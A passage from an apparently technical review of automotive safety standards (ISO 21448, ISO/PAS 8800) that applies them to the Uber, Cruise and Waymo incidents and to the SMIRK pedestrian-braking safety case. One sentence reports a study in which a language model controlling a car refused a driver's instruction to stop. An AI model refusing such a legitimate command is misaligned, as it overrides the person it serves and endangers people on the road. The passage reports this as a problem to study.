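Here too an analyst would have needed two hazardous events. In the first, another vehicle throws a pedestrian into the car's path. In the second, the car drives off with a person underneath. The two reports do not cover Cruise's safety engineering, so its list of hazards is not public. But some staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that they would have removed the first event from a list. Cruise had probably considered the second in some form. It later recalled 950 cars because, in its own words as quoted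 by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". The software could therefore keep a car stationary after a collision, but the design did not allow for the software misidentifying the type of collision.

An analyst could have identified the hazard without imagining this sequence of events, which was unusual, as Cruise's staff said. In STPA, a team takes the command "pull over" and asks when it would be unsafe. One obvious answer is when a person is under the car, however they got there. A remedy can also work without anticipating the exact sequence. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) mentions waiting for remote confirmation before a car moves after hitting a pedestrian. This would block a lane for a minute or so.

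### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 has terms for failures like these. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system that has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262. It can lie in the specification, which may be incomplete, or in the performance of a sensor or algorithm. A triggering condition activates that weakness. In ISO's example, emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a car ahead. The software's limited accuracy is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a car is the triggering condition.

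Hazardous behaviour causes harm only when somebody in the situation can get hurt and the people involved fail to regain control in time. These two conditions correspond closely to exposure and controllability in ISO 26262. The table applies the model to the two crashes.

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | No provision for jaywalkers; history discarded; braking held back | No provision for collisions between others; car moves before anyone knows where the pedestrian is |
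| Performance insufficiency | Never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Lost track of her; mistook the impact for a side impact |
| Triggering condition | A person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing | A person thrown from the next lane who ends up under the car |
| Hazardous behaviour | Car continues at speed | Car brakes late, then drives off |
| Why nobody regained control | Operator looking at a phone | Nobody on board; remote staff too late |

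In a HAZOP, both columns would have come up under "late" and "intermittent".

The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which it divides into two kinds. Direct misuse can itself trigger the hazardous behaviour, for example when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse, such as a driver falling asleep or an operator watching television, makes the car's errors harder to correct but does not cause them. ISO expects teams to analyse the safeguard against misuse in the same way as the driving function, because a camera that monitors the driver has insufficiencies and triggering conditions of its own. Uber's cars had a camera facing the operator, but it only recorded. After the crash, the company fitted one that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

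Uber could not have followed ISO 21448 in 2018, because even the preliminary version did not appear until 2019. The 2022 edition was the first to cover every level of automation. The standard applies to vehicles in series production, so a test car would be outside its scope even now, although a developer could still use its method.

### Four areas of scenarios

The standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. These examples are based on the crashes:

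| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses between junctions, and the team has seen the software misjudge this | A pedestrian uses a marked crossing in daylight |
| Unknown | A person lies under the car after a collision that the software misreads | An odd scene that nobody foresaw but the car handles well |

The work is to shrink the two hazardous areas. For known hazardous scenarios, a team can change the system, restrict where it operates, hand control to a person or guard against misuse. Uber did all of these after Tempe. It rewrote the prediction software, limited tests to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop and put a second person back in the car. Unknown hazardous scenarios first have to be discovered, and Ansys' *What is SOTIF* describes turning them into known ones as a priority. Nobody can show that the unknown hazardous area is empty. ASAM's *Automotive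 Industry Insights* gives a more modest aim, which is that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and the chance of meeting further unsafe ones is sufficiently low.

The weak point of this scheme is the label "known", because knowledge of a scenario is useful only if it reaches the people who write the requirements. Uber's trainers and operators knew about jaywalkers, and the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. The label "not hazardous" can also be wrong. If Cruise's engineers classed pulling over after a side impact as harmless, they were relying on the software to recognise a side impact correctly.

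### How far a car must drive without a failure

To decide what "sufficiently low" means, a team sets an acceptance criterion, the level of risk it regards as reasonable. The criterion can be qualitative. A team might accept an unwanted steering correction if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of wind that drivers are known to cope with. The criterion can also be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident in so many kilometres. The team then needs a validation target, a test result that would show the criterion is met. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a certain length with no hazardous behaviour.

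The necessary length follows from a short calculation. Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving d kilometres without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−λd)

For 95 per cent confidence, the team wants this probability to be at most 5 per cent if the true rate is as bad as the limit. Setting e^(−λd) = 0.05 gives

d = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

If the criterion is one fatal collision per 100 million km, the cars must cover 300 million km without one. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would take almost seven years to drive that far. If one fatal collision occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 / λ, or 470 million km.

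Uber could have learned little from its clean record. If all 50,000 trips covered the full 18 km loop, the fleet had driven about 900,000 km on that route. With no deaths in that distance, the same formula would have let Uber say with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate was below one per 300,000 km.

A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of driving the whole distance without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the limit. The calculation also assumes that the software and the mix of roads stay the same throughout, but developers update their software many times in seven years.

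Developers can shorten the distance by counting something more frequent than deaths. Suppose one in ten failures to brake happens where it could kill somebody, and people prevent the harm in 49 out of 50 of those cases. One failure in 500 is then fatal, the limit becomes one failure per 200,000 km, and 600,000 km of driving is enough. But both fractions, the first for exposure and the second for controllability, are guesses, and they are probably too optimistic if the conditions that cause the failure also make it more dangerous.

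A team can also test one triggering condition at a time. If a car meets a jaywalker once every 1,000 km and the team accepts one failure in 100,000 encounters, it needs 300,000 encounters without a failure. That would take 300 million km of driving on the road, but the team can stage the encounters in simulation if the simulated sensor errors are realistic. Testing this way only works for conditions that somebody has already listed.

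### A recall over closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's robotaxi software failed to handle freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

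Waymo must have known that freeways have construction zones. The filing does not include a hazard list, but the second reason suggests that the list lacked a combination of hazards, in which a closed lane is next to some other hazard and the car has to choose. A team that analyses one hazard at a time may specify a sound response to each and never decide which takes precedence. Waymo's earlier flood recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also involved a specific situation, in which a car on a road with a 64 km/h limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on.

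Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars, improved its recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a zone. The cars returned to freeways in late June. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times a few days after a further software update. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Listing a triggering condition is therefore only a first step, because "closed lane" covers many arrangements of cones, signs and traffic.

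### What fleet crash data can add

Robotaxi fleets now drive far enough for their crash records to be useful for some of this work. If the criterion is one minor injury per million km, three million km without one is enough evidence that it is met. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins says the company's data confirm a reduction in the types of crash caused by impairment, distraction or error. Such data can support a claim about average risk if the comparison is with human drivers on similar roads. Crash reports can also alert a regulator. NHTSA received two reports of Cruise cars in crashes involving pedestrians, and found public reports of two more incidents, in which cars encroached on people in crosswalks.

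An average is little help in assessing a particular hazardous event. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, mostly from behind, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. A team that built its hazard list from this record would have concentrated on rear-end collisions. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the fleet on the road by calling the event extremely rare and pointing to the overall safety record.

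Crash data also depend on what companies report. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so statistics compiled from them would have included the collision but not the second hazardous event.

Near misses do not appear in crash data. Waymo's filing describes 13 entries into construction zones and mentions no collision in any of them, yet each was hazardous behaviour of the kind that developers following ISO 21448 should monitor in operation. For a hazard analysis, the rate of such entries would be more useful than the crash rate, because a team could measure it before anyone was hurt. To calculate it, an outside analyst would also need the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly, which the filing does not give.

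## ISO/PAS 8800: extending ISO 26262 to learned components

A developer can follow ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and still not know how many training images a pedestrian detector needs, or how to tell whether it has learned enough from them. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the type of model most detectors use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for the learned parts of a car. Seven years before its publication, researchers had already described much of what was missing.

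### Five gaps in ISO 26262

In 2017, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo reviewed the standard's ten parts in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They found five areas where the standard does not suit machine learning, all in the parts on hazard analysis and software.

| Area | Problem | Recommendation | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Drivers who trust the automation too much can come to harm although nothing malfunctions | Widen the definition of a hazard | ISO 21448 covers hazards without a fault, including foreseeable misuse |
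| Faults | Training sets, learning algorithms and network layouts have faults of their own | Require fault-finding tools made for machine learning | ISO/PAS 8800 adds a model of how AI errors arise and a safety analysis of datasets |
| Training sets | Examples replace the complete specification that the standard assumes | Accept partial specifications, specify the training set and measure its coverage | ISO/PAS 8800 requires data requirements that trace to safety requirements |
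| Extent of learning | A network that turns camera images directly into steering has no stable parts to review | Allow machine learning only inside components | ISO/PAS 8800 applies to all AI methods and has an annex on identifying software units in neural networks |
| Software techniques | Many required techniques make sense only for written code | State the purpose of a technique instead of its details | ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning |

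The point about drivers is only partly settled, because Salay and colleagues also meant drivers who lose their skill when the car does most of the steering. Such a driver may follow every instruction and still react badly when the system fails.

Salay and colleagues gave the rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall as an example of a partial specification. Software can use this rule to reject false detections, but not to find pedestrians the detector misses. They doubted that more data alone would ever lower the error rate enough for high ASILs, and called for safeguards such as a second recogniser with a different model and different training data.

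ISO 26262 lists 75 software techniques, 34 of which concern single units of software. About 40 per cent of those 34, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, do not apply to a learned component. Others, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, carry over unchanged because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. ISO/PAS 8800 includes this technique in its own test requirements. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong to the lower ASILs, so ISO 26262 left the widest gap for the most dangerous functions.

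### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

The full title is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that needs a shorter approval process than a full International Standard. It applies to production road vehicles except mopeds, and ISO names three causes of dangerous behaviour that it addresses:

- An output insufficiency is an inadequate answer from a model that works as its developers built it, such as a missed pedestrian at dusk.
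- A systematic error is a mistake in development, such as software that swaps two colour channels in the car but not in training.
- A random hardware error is a physical fault, such as a memory failure that changes one of the network's weights.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specialised standards. A team therefore uses the ratings from its analyses under those standards, and any mistake in them carries through to the learned component.

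Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain which standard applies to each part of a vehicle function that uses AI. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model. ISO 26262 covers the rest of the function, including ordinary software within the AI system, such as code that resizes camera images before the model receives them. ISO 21448 also applies if the function depends on complex sensors such as cameras. It doesn't apply to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, though ISO/PAS 8800 does.

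### One missed pedestrian under three standards

If a driverless car in town fails to brake for a person in a dark coat at dusk, a team would use each standard to examine a different part of the problem.

| Standard | What the team examines | What it does about the dusk case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | How dangerous it is if the car does not brake for a pedestrian, and which faults could cause this | Sets an ASIL and a safety goal, and protects against faults such as a broken camera cable |
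| ISO 21448 | Which conditions could cause the same behaviour without a fault | Lists dusk and dark clothing as triggering conditions, sets an acceptance criterion, and may bar the car from driving after sunset |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Why the model misses people in those conditions | Sets requirements for detection at dusk, collects dusk images, tests them separately and monitors the cars in use |

The team might rate the event S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. It should not rate dusk as a separate situation, because the lower exposure class would reduce the ASIL.

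The team has to use the acceptance criterion to work out how many pedestrians the detector may miss, because the ASIL does not specify that number. The team then has to pass it on to the people who train the detector.

### From a safety requirement to a tested detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the requirements, data, design and testing of a stop-sign detector. The detector must find stop signs in 95 per cent of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and require the reported position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

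A percentage like this can hide dangerous failures in particular conditions. If 5 per cent of the test frames with pedestrians come from dusk, a detector that misses every pedestrian at dusk but finds all the others would pass a 95 per cent requirement. Hawkins therefore adds a robustness requirement that the detector reach its minimum score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or half-hidden signs.

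The score is the mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit the signs. Hawkins sets the minimum at 0.90 but notes that developers still have to show that this minimum satisfies the three original requirements. A detector might reach 0.90 by making up for missed signs with well-fitting boxes.

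ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to link their data requirements to the safety requirements. For the pedestrian, a requirement to detect people at dusk would mean that the dataset must include dusk images. Hawkins calls for images of every viable combination of conditions. The list of conditions has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type. Even if half the combinations never occur, that is only about 1.4 images of each type of sign per remaining combination.

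The developers in the example fill some of the gaps by adding artificial fog, glare and rain, some of it made with generative AI, and check samples of the results. Such images help only if they resemble what the camera would record. The original images also come from Germany, although the car is for British roads. The developers remove the signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add the British signs that German roads lack.

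Developers can also design the rest of the system to limit the harm from a model's errors. Skoglund and colleagues describe an electric car in which a network estimates the battery's charge. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery until it overheats. A simple monitor measures voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before that happens. Engineers can then place many of the safety requirements on the monitor, which they know how to check. But if the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure, some of those requirements still apply to the network.

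A monitor for missed pedestrians would be much harder to build. A battery has a known safe temperature range, but no simple measurement shows that a camera has missed a person. Radar or lidar may detect something in the road, but to decide whether to brake hard for it, the car needs a second perception system with errors of its own.

When tests reveal misses at dusk, the developers look for the cause. They can use familiar methods such as fault tree analysis, HAZOP and FMEA, including the version of FMEA that Torc adapted to training. If the data has too few dusk images, they add more, but if the camera records too little contrast for any model, the car needs a different camera.

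People who did not develop the model should assemble the final test images. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps a score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the testers' scale. Someone has to convert that haze level into metres of visibility before the car can use it as a limit. If a model meets its requirements only in some conditions, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to report this to the team responsible for the larger system. That team might restrict the stop-sign detector to light fog, or lower the driverless car's speed at dusk.

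Monitoring continues after the car goes on sale because the training data gradually become outdated. For example, a city may replace its street lamps, which changes how people look to the camera at dusk. ISO includes retraining, revalidation and reapproval among the possible responses.

The developers collect the results in an assurance argument. The argument states a claim, such as that the detector finds pedestrians at dusk reliably enough, and gives the reasoning and evidence for it. It has to cover the choice of threshold as well as the test results, because a good score against the wrong threshold is weak evidence for the claim.

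### Perception components rated QM

A team might never apply these steps to a component it has rated QM. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that such components can still cause dangerous behaviour.

Their worked example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned perception component helps check that the car is on a suitable road. In the hazardous event, the car is on a similar road close to the motorway, but the component identifies the road as the motorway. The system offers to steer and the driver accepts. The system then calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or object.

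Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which gives QM. They then analysed it under ISO 21448. By their account, that standard requires a team to assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, even if exposure is low. A tree of possible causes leads from the collision back to a flaw in the component's training.

Abbaspour and colleagues are right that QM does not mean harmless. But the rating in their example is also open to challenge, because raising any one of the three classes by one step gives ASIL A. A car that leaves its lane on a two-way road can hit oncoming traffic head-on, which would justify S3. E3 may be more accurate in regions where service roads run beside motorways for long distances. They also write that drivers may not know which conditions the system needs, which is hard to reconcile with C2.

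They justify QM in their worksheet by noting that the driver is responsible for switching the system on only where it is safe. This confuses responsibility with controllability, because a driver can be fully to blame for a crash they had no realistic chance of preventing.

A stricter rating would solve only part of the problem. With an ASIL, ISO 26262 would require stronger protection against broken electronics and programming errors, but a component without such faults could still confuse the two roads. The exposure rating also does not account for the nearby motorway causing the failure. The main mistake is therefore relying on ISO 26262 alone, and the doubtful rating makes that mistake worse.

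In a real car, the component would probably not stay at QM. Abbaspour and colleagues write that this kind of perception also supports lane keeping and emergency braking, so the component would inherit the highest level assigned to those functions. Becker and colleagues rated every lane centering hazard in cars ASIL B or higher.

Almost any event that could injure someone has severity and controllability above zero, so a team that follows the proposed rule will assess nearly everything. It will then need another way to decide what to work on first, such as estimating how often each triggering condition occurs.

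The paper then gives nine example requirements for the component, some of which conflict. One requires at least 99 per cent correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the component classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99 per cent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The limit of one error is much stricter but may still be too loose. At 100 km/h, it allows one error per 1,000 km. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million km, so at most one error in a thousand could lead to such an event.

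Another requirement is that the car slow to 10 km/h if its estimated position drifts by more than three metres in 30 seconds. This could cause a rear-end collision on a motorway, where the system is supposed to operate, though it may be sensible on a quiet service road.

### How much guidance it gives

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 says that it is "not possible" to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. ISO adds that the document does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Critics say this leaves developers with goals but too little help in meeting them.

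ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that, before training starts, someone has turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that developers of Level 3 systems do not have such targets. Hawkins's example illustrates the difficulty, because it refers to a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles without giving the number or the calculation that leads to 95 per cent.

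The guidance is harder to apply to language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each with the same 30 commands, in an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into commands for the car. Some answers arrived in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the models that do better on other tasks took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. One model refused an instruction to stop.

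Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a problem of value alignment, which in ISO/PAS 8800 means that a system behaves in line with human values and its intended purpose. They found only a few short sections on the subject. One suggestion is to specify the desired values, which could mean writing them into a language model's instructions, but they consider this untested in safety-critical settings. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model also has little control over how its supplier trained it, and can hardly link the training data to its own safety requirements if another company chose that data for other purposes.

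Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) defend the specification in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. They say it does more than patch AI onto a conventional approach, emphasise that each project builds its own assurance argument, and recommend the specification as an interim solution for other industries.

ISO/PAS 8800 also names more techniques than its critics suggest. ISO's draft of August 2024 has an annex with sections on redundancy, inputs unlike the training data, confidence calibration, extra training images and maps that show which parts of an image influenced an answer. The published version has an annex of about 15 pages with the same title. Pavlitska and colleagues call ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but conclude that the existing standards together do not fully cover the weaknesses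 of neural networks.

A list of techniques does not show how much of each is enough. A reviewer using ISO 26262 can look up which methods it recommends for ASIL D. An assurance argument leaves more to judgement, so two reviewers may disagree about whether 500 dusk images are enough. Requiring a fixed number would not settle the matter, because a developer could meet it with 500 images of one street on one evening, so the reviewer has to look at what the images contain.

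### The revision and ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/PAS 8800 is still current, but on 10 February 2026 ISO recorded that it would be revised. In October, ISO registered projects for two full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any type of AI, as a basis for more detailed requirements in later parts, for example on machine learning. Developers who want more specific rules for their detectors will therefore probably have to wait for those parts. A separate DIN project, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

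ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, gives similar guidance for all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also classifies AI technology by how far existing standards can show that it is safe, and they are sufficient for Class I. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from TR 5469 to road vehicles, including its patterns for redundancy, but does not use the classes explicitly.

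TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not require them. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for a draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. The proposal for the requirements, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements*, mentions mobile robots alongside autonomous vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover robot makers, so they need the new requirements more than carmakers do.

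## A pedestrian emergency brake: from hazard to test threshold

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to work out what scores a detector must reach, and few publish how they do it. One public example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies released its code and images, along with a complete safety case for its learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the steps from two hazards to the detector's test results.

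### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a driver, who steers and can brake at any time. Its radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit them. If less than four seconds remain, the software takes the latest camera image and makes three checks:

1. A pedestrian detector looks for a person and draws a box around them. It is a YOLOv5 network, a common type that finds and classifies objects in one pass over the image.
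2. An anomaly detector checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
3. A few fixed rules exclude the impossible, such as a flying pedestrian.

If the object passes all three checks, the car brakes at full power.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3 per cent of its size and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs figures like those in its training data well and other objects badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unfamiliar. When the error is large, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver and ignores the object for the rest of the encounter, even if later images look normal. A driverless car could not respond this way, because it has no driver to brake.

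Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain very small so they could finish the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing upright or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

### Why braking for nothing is a hazard

In a HARA workshop, the team identified two hazards, both of which can kill. SMIRK may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake when no pedestrian is in the way, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated controllability as high for the missed pedestrian, since the driver can brake, and as very low for ghost braking, since the driver cannot counteract it.

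Borg and colleagues give no exposure ratings or ASILs. If both hazards were rated S3 and E3, the missed pedestrian, at C1, would get ASIL A, and ghost braking, at C3, would get ASIL C. The higher rating for ghost braking is reasonable even in a system meant to protect pedestrians, because the system itself creates that danger. When SMIRK misses someone, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without it. *Dual-AEB* (2024) gives the example of a conventional system that may brake for a person pictured in a bus advertisement.

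The balance changes without a driver, because missing a pedestrian is then rated C3 as well. It also depends on traffic, and SMIRK's operational design domain has no other vehicles that could hit the car from behind. The team's severity rating for ghost braking makes sense only for the busier roads that the domain excludes.

### The AMLAS method

The team organised its argument using AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages.

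| Stage | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements on the model capture their intent |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Learning | That the type of model and its settings suit the task, and that it passes the developers' own tests |
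| 5. Verification | That it also passes on data that played no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | That it still meets the requirements inside the whole system |

Each stage has a template for part of the argument, with a main claim, supporting claims and places for the evidence. SMIRK's safety case has 34 documents of this kind. The whole argument depends on the assumption, stated at the top, that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements. RISE also assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262.

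### From one sentence to six thresholds

The system's one safety requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision (the "if") and a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data (the "only if").

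The second step changes the meaning, because some pedestrians look unfamiliar and some familiar-looking objects are not pedestrians. A detector that rejects everything unfamiliar will prevent some ghost braking, but it will also ignore people who look different from those in its training data.

The team then set limits that testers could measure. Several came from AMLAS or from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), a study of a self-driving car in town.

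| Measure | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | An example in AMLAS |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | Earlier research on monitoring neural networks |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | The same research |
| Runs of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
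| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Going faster would hardly shorten the stopping distance |

The 80 metres has a physical basis, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. Most of the other numbers depend on judgement. Hawkins and colleagues offered the 93 per cent only to illustrate what a requirement might look like. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked in their simulator, which shows the figure is achievable there but doesn't establish that it is safe. Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 centimetres because they considered it a sufficient margin.

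Gauerhof and colleagues allowed one miss in five images because their camera took 30 images a second and the software that used the detections ignored changes lasting a single image. SMIRK processes only 10 images a second, so the same rule allows gaps in detection three times as long. Five images take half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how to derive such limits from the hazard. A team decides how many failures it can tolerate over a given distance, estimates how often the situation occurs, and works out how many images the detector must get right each time. Suppose a carmaker tolerates one ghost braking in 100,000 km, and the radar reports a harmless object on a collision course every 100 km. SMIRK may brake for at most one such object in 1,000.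 Each object appears in about 40 images during the last four seconds.

If a single false detection triggers the brakes and errors in successive images are independent, an error rate of 0.1 per cent per image makes the car brake for about one object in 25. That means ghost braking every 2,500 km, 40 times as often as the carmaker's target allows. But if the detector misjudges one object in 1,000 in every image of that object, and never misjudges the others, the rate per image is the same and the car meets the target exactly. The limit of 0.1 per cent is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also knows how errors cluster.

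### The data

All the images come from the simulator. Borg and colleagues used eight human figures and recorded each in 616 scenarios, varying speed, direction and distance. They also recorded five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, which should not trigger the brakes.

Each dataset contained different figures, to avoid near-duplicates that can make a test too easy. The detector was trained on two men, one woman and a cylinder. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model ran the final test, which used a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

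This makes the test more demanding, but it weakens the claim that the data are balanced, because the detector learned from only three of the eight figures. The team modelled the mix of all eight on people killed in Swedish pedestrian accidents and added more women for fairness. The simulator's catalogue also had no girls and no female road workers.

### What the tests found

These are the results of the final test for the four limits that the anomaly detector affects:

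| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (not met) | 0.015% |
| Runs with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% (not met) |

The position error was never more than 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second to process. The first row understates the detector's performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. When an image did show a pedestrian, the detector on its own found them 99.9 per cent of the time.

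Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement. But for the runs of five images, they compare the result with a limit of 3 per cent, while the written requirement allows only 1 per cent. Under the written requirement, the pedestrian detector fails to meet one limit on its own and a different limit when the anomaly detector is added.

The detector exceeded the limit on false detections partly because of how the team counted them. Testers compare the detector's box with the true one by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is below 0.5, the detection counts as false, even if the box contains part of a real person. About half of the 330 false detections were badly fitting boxes on children, for whom braking would have been right, and the rest were pyramids. Counting only the pyramids gives a rate of about 0.1 per cent, right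 at the limit.

That rate still looks better than it should, because 97 per cent of the test images show a pedestrian and so cannot cause ghost braking. The detector mistook a pyramid for a pedestrian in almost 3 per cent of the roughly 5,900 images within 80 metres that show no pedestrian. A radar on a real road would probably report many more harmless objects than pedestrians.

The team had set the detector's confidence threshold to keep false detections at 0.1 per cent on the development images, where the only shape was a cylinder. With spheres and cones, the rate rose to 0.42 per cent. The anomaly detector was meant to solve this problem of a threshold tuned on familiar objects failing on new ones.

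### The pedestrian the anomaly detector rejected

The anomaly detector rejected every geometric shape and reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, which is nine extra misses for each false detection it removed. All the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car.

The results by subgroup show who was missed:

| Figure in the final test | Misses, detector alone | Misses with anomaly detector |
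|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

When the system missed a child, the child was usually more than 80 metres away, where a child takes up only a few pixels and the requirements no longer apply. Borg and colleagues examined children separately as the most troublesome group and found that the system met its required limits for them.

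The paper lists the construction worker's results under "males", although he is the only man in the final test. Each figure appears in about 31,000 images within 50 metres. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the complete system missed the worker in more than 8 per cent of his images, above the limit of 7 per cent. This is not visible in the average of 3.2 per cent. The anomaly detector probably rejected him as an unfamiliar input, as its requirement specified, because he looks unlike the three figures in the training data.

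For a driver assistance system, this trade-off could be defensible because the driver can brake for the worker. A team would have to make that case openly, and adding workers to the training data would be a better remedy. The problem is more serious because SMIRK ignores an object after rejecting it once, so a single error can prevent braking for a whole encounter. The share of encounters with at least one wrong rejection would therefore be a more useful measure than the share of images wrongly rejected.

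People entering or leaving the camera's view were also hard to detect. The detector alone missed them in 16 per cent of images, and these misses probably account for all 165 that it made within 50 metres.

### Tests of the whole system

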